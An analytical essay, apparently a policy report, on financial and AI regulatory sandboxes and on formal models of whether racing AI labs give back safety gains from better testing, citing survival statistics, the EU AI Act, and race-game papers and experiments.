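Two studies found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than firms outside the sandbox. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that 76% of the firms that tested in the first round were still active in Britain about two years later, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA had turned down. With only 24 firms in one group and about 45 in the other, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Cornelli and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger sample, with 75% of sandbox firms still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

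Because of selection bias, neither comparison shows that the sandbox helps firms survive. The FCA admits well-prepared firms, which are more likely to survive anyway. Suppose 100 firms apply. Half are strong, with an 80% chance of surviving, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. The FCA can partly tell them apart, so it admits 20 strong firms and five weak ones. Even if the sandbox has no effect, 72% of the admitted firms will survive, compared with 56% of the rest. That 16-point gap is almost as large as the one the FCA found.

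Matching firms by age and industry helps only a little, since it doesn't account for the quality of a firm's product or managers. It would be better for the FCA to choose by lottery among applicants who meet the criteria. With 142 applicants in a year and room for perhaps 14, it could probably do this without turning away many firms it would otherwise have admitted, at least if several of the rejected ones were good enough. The FCA could also compare the firms it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Outside researchers can't do this because the FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected firms.

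### Do firms get their licences sooner?

Among payments firms and general insurance intermediaries, the FCA processed applications from sandbox firms in about 60% of the usual time. It warned that the samples were small and that sandbox firms often had more complex business models than ordinary applicants, which would make the time saving more impressive.

But the 40% cut covers only the time after the firm applied for its licence, and leaves out the weeks of help it had already received. The FCA doesn't give the number of days for sandbox firms. In a separate scheme for asset managers, ordinary applications took 199 days and those with extra support took 102. If a sandbox firm's application would also have taken 199 days, a 40% cut would save it about 80 days. At today's pace, the firm would first wait 70 to 105 days to hear whether it could enter the sandbox. A firm that knows what licence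 it needs may therefore do just as well by applying directly, and the FCA suggests that such firms might prefer to.

Without a sandbox, a firm with an unusual product may face a much longer delay or get no licence at all. The sandbox probably saves these firms the most time, but no one can measure how long they would have taken without it.

The main obstacle is often something other than the regulator. Some firms in the first two rounds couldn't run their tests as planned because no bank would give them an account, and others because they couldn't find a partner. By the end of 2023, only 44% of the wholesale finance firms that the FCA had accepted had tested their product.

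FF News' *Support for Innovative Products and New Firms* reports that since 2025 the FCA has promised every sandbox firm an authorisation case officer from the start. This should save time in the same way as the extra meetings with FDA staff that came with the American drug vouchers.

### Has anyone measured harm to customers?

Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. The FCA's own evaluation relies mostly on case studies and couldn't establish that the sandbox had lowered prices or improved competitors' products. There seems to be no published comparison of complaints, losses or compensation between firms in the sandbox and similar firms outside it.

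One test did measure a benefit. HSBC and the start-up Pariti tried an app to help customers save, in a trial that the FCA's behavioural economists helped design. Customers who used the app's automatic rules saved around 20% more than similar people who didn't take part. More tests could follow this design and measure harm as well as savings.

Firm survival is a poor substitute for such figures because a firm can survive by overcharging its customers, even though its collapse can also hurt them.

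If the sandbox caused the whole survival gap, 25% more firms would still be in business (75% instead of 60%). By the break-even condition, total harm would then fall only if each firm did roughly 20% less harm, or better, than it would have without the sandbox. The safeguards and the changes to business models might achieve that, but there is no evidence either way.

Admission to a sandbox can also make a firm look safer than it is. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that customers and investors may not be able to tell reliable products from those that depend on government support, and that regulators may favour some companies. The FCA now discourages firms from applying mainly to get an endorsement, presumably because some have done so.

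### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI systems in every industry. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, where a company can develop and test a system under an agreed plan, sometimes in real conditions. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

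Sandboxes are meant to both improve safety and speed up market entry. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists the main benefits as better policy, products that comply with the law and safer products for consumers. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the report that a company receives at the end as a way to "facilitate and accelerate access to the market". Authorities have three months to decide on an application, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*.

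A company in the sandbox still has to comply with the Act. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the company remains liable for any damage it causes. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

The exit report can save time later, because the bodies that check whether a high-risk system complies with the Act must take it into account, with the aim of speeding up their assessment (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reproduces the rule). But the makers of many high-risk systems do this assessment themselves, so they have no outside review to speed up. Companies also have less reason to hurry into a sandbox because the Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces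 New Rules* explains.

### American, British and Chinese schemes

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would relax rules much further than the FCA has. As introduced, the bill would let AI companies ask the White House science office for two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable for up to ten years in total. A company would have to describe the risks and how it would limit them. The agency responsible for the rule would have 90 days to respond, and if it didn't, it would be treated as having no objection. An agency too overworked to respond in time would therefore let risky products through, instead of delaying safe ones as it would under an ordinary approval rule.

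Under a scheme Utah started in 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax state rules for a company for up to a year, with one extension. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which AI from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first check 250 renewals in each class of drug. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 100 renewals, the doctors would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If it made one in every 1,000, the chance would be only 22%. The check is therefore likely to catch an unreliable system, but it can't show that a system is safe enough for hundreds of thousands of patients.

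The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The lab would relax particular regulations for supervised trials in fields such as healthcare, transport and manufacturing, and officials could stop a trial if the risks became unacceptable. The government also wanted a quick way to make successful changes permanent.

The FCA has also opened a "Supercharged Sandbox" that gives firms data, software and powerful computers for developing AI. It supported 23 of the 132 first-round applicants, according to the FCA's *Theme 4*. Firms work on prototypes rather than selling to customers, so it is closer to a technical sandbox than to the FCA's original scheme.

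China's pilot-testing bases are also mainly shared facilities. The State Council called for a national set of them in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. In Chinese industry, pilot testing is the stage between a laboratory prototype and full production, and a base gives companies the computing power, data and realistic settings they need for it. The plan is meant to spread AI through the economy, so speed is the main aim. A base could still improve safety if hospitals or factories insisted on seeing its test results before buying a system.

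### What the schemes can stop and what they reveal

| Scheme | What officials can stop | What they publish | How findings can change the general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | the test, or full authorisation after it | names of firms that start testing | FCA can change its own rules |
| EU AI sandboxes | the test | annual reports; exit reports only if both sides agree | authorities and the Commission can use them in guidance |
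| SANDBOX Act, as introduced | the waiver | annual report to Congress | Congress could change the law |
| Utah | the agreement | annual report to state legislators | legislators can change state law |

Sandboxes do the most for safety when other companies can learn from the results. If a test shows that an automated adviser misjudges older customers, every firm with a similar product should know. But firms share their plans with the FCA in confidence, and the EU's rules let a company keep its exit report from the public (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu). Without confidentiality, fewer firms would apply, because competitors could read about their failures. Regulators could solve much of the problem by publishing the faults they found without naming the firm. In a 2026 policy note, CybeRights similarly argues that the EU's sandboxes will succeed only if authorities design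 them for learning.

Utah has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI office studied mental-health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law covering all suppliers of them, including those outside the scheme. Among other things, the law requires the chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

### Frontier models

None of these schemes is designed to test a frontier model before release, though the EU's comes closest. The Omnibus allows the European Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox for systems it supervises directly, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A chatbot from OpenAI or Google could qualify, although smaller companies have priority. But the sandbox would cover the chatbot, not the underlying model, over which the Commission has separate powers.

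A sandbox is useful to a company only if the company needs a licence or faces a rule that the regulator could relax. A frontier lab can already release a new model in the United States without federal approval, so it has little reason to accept supervision in return for a waiver. It has more to gain when its customers enter a sandbox, because a bank or hospital that gets permission to use AI for a new purpose will need a model and may well buy one from a frontier lab.

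Sandboxes may therefore speed up the spread of frontier models without slowing their release. The regulator will check whether the bank's product treats customers fairly, but a six-month trial of a savings app won't show whether the underlying model can help someone break into a power station.

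## Does competition cancel the safety gained from better testing?

Competition probably cancels only part of the gain, according to most formal models of AI races. When a technology becomes safer, a lab can move faster at the same risk, and a close rival gives it a strong reason to do so. The models differ in how much of the gain is lost this way, and in one of them faster safety progress can lead labs to slow down. All of them treat safety as a single quantity, such as a lab's safety effort or accumulated knowledge. Testing is only one part of that, so the models are at best a rough guide to the effect of better tests.

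### Drivers in safer cars

Risk compensation can happen without any rival. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules had led people to drive more "intensely" (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). He concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed this, citing other studies that found seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths.

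The effect is hard to measure on ordinary roads, partly because drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer. Motor racing gives cleaner data. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. There were more crashes, but drivers were still less likely to be injured, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?* Econlib cites a 2010 study of a head-and-neck restraint that almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased.

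So these drivers kept much of the safety gain even though they were competing. But a neck restraint protects only the person wearing it, and extra crashes endanger everyone else nearby with no benefit to them. Most of the potential victims of a dangerous AI model are in the same position as those bystanders.

### One lab with no rivals

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out what a single lab would do. Outsiders do the safety work, and the lab then decides how capable an AI system to deploy. It picks the capability C that maximises

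e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Here S is the amount of safety work, C is the system's capability, and e^(−C/S) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. C is zero for the most capable system that is certainly safe. The number k is how much better the lab considers life without more advanced AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. The table applies this formula with k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

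| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Risk of catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 7 | 58% | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 15 | 61% | 3 | 17% |

With no limit, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely. The post gives aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once people were flying about as fast and as often as they wanted to, further safety work reduced crashes per flight. The limit of 3 has the same effect in the table.

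The result also depends on k. If k is zero, the risk stays at 63% no matter how much safety work anyone does. If the lab considers life without advanced AI worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work reduces the risk.

These are extreme results from a very simple formula, and the post's author expects compensation to be partial in most real cases, partly because safety work reduces risk until the lab has built something more capable. A commenter objected that AI labs were hardly holding back, so they had no restraint to relax. The author largely agreed, but thought this could well change. By late 2026, labs had begun to hold back more. OpenAI had slowed Astra, and Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. A safety advance might now speed up releases, which it would not have done a few years earlier.

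Testing differs from other safety work because a test by itself changes only what the lab believes. Suppose S is really 2, but the lab thinks it is 4. The lab chooses a capability of 3 and runs a 78% risk, which it believes is 53%. An accurate test would lead it to cut the capability to 1, and the risk would fall to 39%. But if S is really 4 and the lab thinks it is 2, the same accurate test raises the risk from 22% to 53%, because the lab learns that S is higher than it thought and increases the capability from 1 to 3.

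Better measurement therefore helps most when labs are overconfident. They may well be, since AISI found that tests with a fixed computing budget can underestimate what the newest agents can do.

### Spending a safety advance on performance

A lab with rivals has more to gain from trading safety for performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* gives the example of a breakthrough that lets companies align many AI systems with a fairly small loss of performance. Even if everyone learns how to use it, the systems that companies release may be no safer. Modeling Cooperation built the web app with Robert Trager, based on a model by Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe.

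Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. Higher performance means more risk but a better chance of beating the others. Suppose a lab can release a model that scores 100 with a 2% risk of disaster, or one that scores 110 with a 4% risk, and it chooses the safer one. Then a safety advance halves both risks. The lab can now have the score of 110 at the old risk of 2%. If its rivals do the same, nobody has gained any ground and the risk is back where it started. (The numbers are illustrative.)

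A careless lab might have chosen the score of 110 from the beginning. If nobody can build anything better at a reasonable cost, this lab can't use the advance to raise performance, so its risk falls from 4% to 2%. A modest safety advance can therefore do the most good at the companies that care least about safety. If companies are already holding back on performance, only a very large advance is sure to reduce risk, because they reach the performance limit before using all of it.

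The total risk would rise only if the lab accepted more danger than before, for example by releasing an AI model that scores 120 with a 3% risk. This can happen in the theoretical model, but only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. If a safeguard works on today's models but not on much stronger ones, a lab can't use it to justify releasing the stronger ones, and the risk falls.

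The model leaves out the possibility that safety work raises the performance limit by helping researchers build more capable systems, as when a developer trains an AI on tasks that began as a test. A lab at its limit could then trade some of the added safety for performance, though Modeling Cooperation expects it to give up less of that safety than a lab that was far from its limit.

### Rival states and crowded markets

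*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state is willing to cut corners on safety. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the state no longer needs to cut corners.

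They also find that risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety work when rivals are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. This fits the idea of a performance limit. Better testing might lead two armies to field more of their least reliable drones if they have been holding them back, but it should mostly prevent accidents if they are already fielding everything they have.

The number of competitors also affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm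 than good. According to Dziuda in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race in this model. It can still reduce risk in a small market, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, but it increases risk in a crowded one. A cheap shared testing tool might have a similar effect, because it frees up staff and computing power. If so, the same tool could be safer in a market with three frontier labs than in one with ten.

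### Gan's estimate of the loss

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain labs lose by racing. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger at every later stage, so a lab that goes slowly reaches the dangerous stages better prepared.

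A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Saving a month is worth 2.75% to the lab, of which 0.25% comes from getting the prize sooner and 2.5% from the better odds of winning it. But the lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the industry's cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a rule bound all three labs to the same pace, a cut of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay, because one of them would win the prize in any case. The racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%.

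Gan then models more productive safety research. If research became 1.25 times as productive and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66.1%. The table also gives his results for larger improvements.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | Share of computing on capability research | Risk after labs adjust | Part of the gain given back |
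|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

The labs lose between 26% and 34% of the safety gain to competition. At double productivity they reach the performance maximum of 95%, since safety takes the other 5%. This is presumably why they lose a smaller share of the gain than at 1.5 times productivity. As in the earlier example, a cap on performance limits the loss of safety.

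Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that the Accord leaves the labs' speed unchanged, because each lab still gains as much from arriving early. The Accord's audits could reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall to 53.6%, but the labs would put all the rest into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1%.

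All of these figures are illustrative. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, competition for the prize explains much less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Each lab also picks one speed and keeps it for the whole period, whatever its rivals do.

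Running tests 1.25 times as fast would not make safety research 1.25 times as productive. If testing made up a fifth of safety research and the other parts stayed the same, making tests 25% more productive would make the research as a whole only 5% more productive. The gain would be much smaller than in Gan's example, and so would the amount that labs could give back through competition.

### When faster safety progress slows the race

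Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their September model has two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances on its own at a constant speed g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Only when either firm's capability is ahead of safety do both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety. Each behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own plan. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, and that the hazard λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. There are then three cases:

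- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.45, the firms race if safety advances at half of top speed, because the hazard is below both boundaries, 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The hazard is now above both, so the firms pace themselves. Faster safety progress makes restraint less of a sacrifice, because a firm that keeps level with safety gives up only 20% of its top speed instead of 50%.

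But racing can persist. In the middle case, two firms that expect each other to race will both race, even though both would be better off pacing. If the danger grows in proportion to how far capability has run ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. If safety starts far behind, the leading firm races forever, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. This is discouraging for today's labs, given METR's doubts about Anthropic's safety evidence.

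### Why the two models disagree

The models differ mainly in what better safety does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the speed at which a firm can advance without danger, while in Gan's model every speed carries some danger and better safety research reduces that danger. Fudenberg and Koh get something like Gan's result when they change the hazard instead of g. If λ in the example fell from 0.45 to 0.15 while safety still advanced at 80% of top speed, the firms would go back to racing.

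Gan's model can also produce something like Fudenberg and Koh's result. When he makes safety research three-quarters as productive as in his main case, the labs put 95% of their computing power into capability research and the risk is 89%. When he raises productivity to the main-case level, they cut that share to 50%. If a lab learns almost nothing about safety from a month of delay, it has little reason to wait. Waiting becomes more worthwhile as safety research improves, but once the research is very good, little danger remains for further delay to reduce, so the labs speed up again.

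The result also depends on whether firms can respond to each other. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back because it knows that its rival will notice if it speeds up, and may then race as well. Gan's labs choose their speeds once, so neither can react to the other. Real labs watch each other and change their plans, so Gan may be too pessimistic on this point. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the safe level is, which no lab knows today.

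Better tests could help a lab pace itself by showing more precisely how far it can safely go. But if they only show that today's models are less dangerous than people feared, they give everyone a reason to go faster.

### Tests that reveal what a rival can do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A lab can't respond to a rival that speeds up in secret, and labs use their best models internally before releasing them.

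Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their September model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace itself can race unnoticed until its new system comes out. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, the firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When the risk is moderate, the firms can pace themselves only if the delay is short enough, but when the risk is high, they can do so however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside labs so that rivals would learn of a broken agreement sooner. The access that Anthropic has given METR is a step in this direction.

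Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows how openness can backfire. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never start again, and neither firm is sure that the other would ever be willing to stop. If news of a stop travels very slowly, each firm may race until disaster strikes, because stopping first would give its rival the lead. If news travels somewhat faster, each firm can wait and stop only after the other has, and this waiting can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. If news travels very fast, stopping first puts a firm at little disadvantage, because its rival can follow almost immediately. But if the firms trust each other too little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

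The size of the gap between rivals also matters. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states that choose between safety and performance. When states learn how capable their rivals are, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are almost level and cut safety drastically to win. Overall, public information makes the race less dangerous than private information, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

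An evaluator would probably do more good by confirming that each lab is keeping to an agreed pace than by publishing every lab's scores. Labs need to know that their rivals are not racing in secret, but a lab that sees it is two points behind in a ranking has a reason to hurry.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play a simple AI race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, which the players split if they were tied.

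Only players who won or tied faced the risk from choosing Unsafe. Those who had chosen it every time had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on their group, and those who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them always chooses Unsafe instead, that player can expect about 109 units in the 10% group, 49 in the 60% group and 12 in the 90% group. Against a Safe opponent, then, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe only in the 10% group. The player who stays Safe against an Unsafe opponent gets only 5.4 units in every group.

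The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the others, and that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the effect sizes and the discussion agree on this one.)

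This looks like risk compensation, but it couldn't have cancelled the safety gain. Even a player in the 10% group who always chose Unsafe faced no more risk than a player in the 60% group who chose it one time in six.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high in the round after an opponent chose Unsafe as in the round after an opponent chose Safe, controlling for the player's own last move and position. This finding is exploratory and doesn't prove that one choice caused the next.

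The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to choose Unsafe slightly less often.

The experiment is also a poor test of the models above. Reckless players could lose only their own money, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt every lab and the public. Players also couldn't run a test, inspect a rival or agree to slow down. Still, the imitation among players is a reason to take secret or suspected corner-cutting seriously, since one lab's haste may spread to others that would have preferred to be careful.

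### If only careful labs adopt the tests

These models mostly assume that a safety advance reaches every competitor. In practice, labs can often choose whether to adopt it, and some people in AI safety worry that only the careful ones will. The extra checks would then slow careful labs but not reckless ones. A lab that got ahead could attract more investment and use its stronger AI models to speed up its own research, so a small lead might grow. Safety research could therefore leave a more reckless company in front than if the research had never been done.

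This worry makes sense for tests that take extra time, but much less for tools that save it. Suppose a careful lab tests each model for six weeks and a reckless lab tests for one, so the careful lab takes five weeks longer per model. If only the careful lab adopts a new test that takes three weeks, the gap grows to eight weeks. If a tool instead lets the careful lab run its existing tests in one week, the gap disappears. Faster testing is therefore one of the few safety improvements that could help careful labs keep up, as long as they don't use the tool to lower their standards.

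Reckless labs may not continue at full speed either. In Gan's main case, if one of the three labs slows down to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is a large improvement but only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down because the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to another lab's slight slowdown by speeding up.

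A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring every lab to run the same tests. It could also pay for the careful labs' safety work, but this is less reliable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers reliably increase safety only if they are much more safety-conscious than their rivals. A lab that is only slightly more careful may spend much of the money on going faster.
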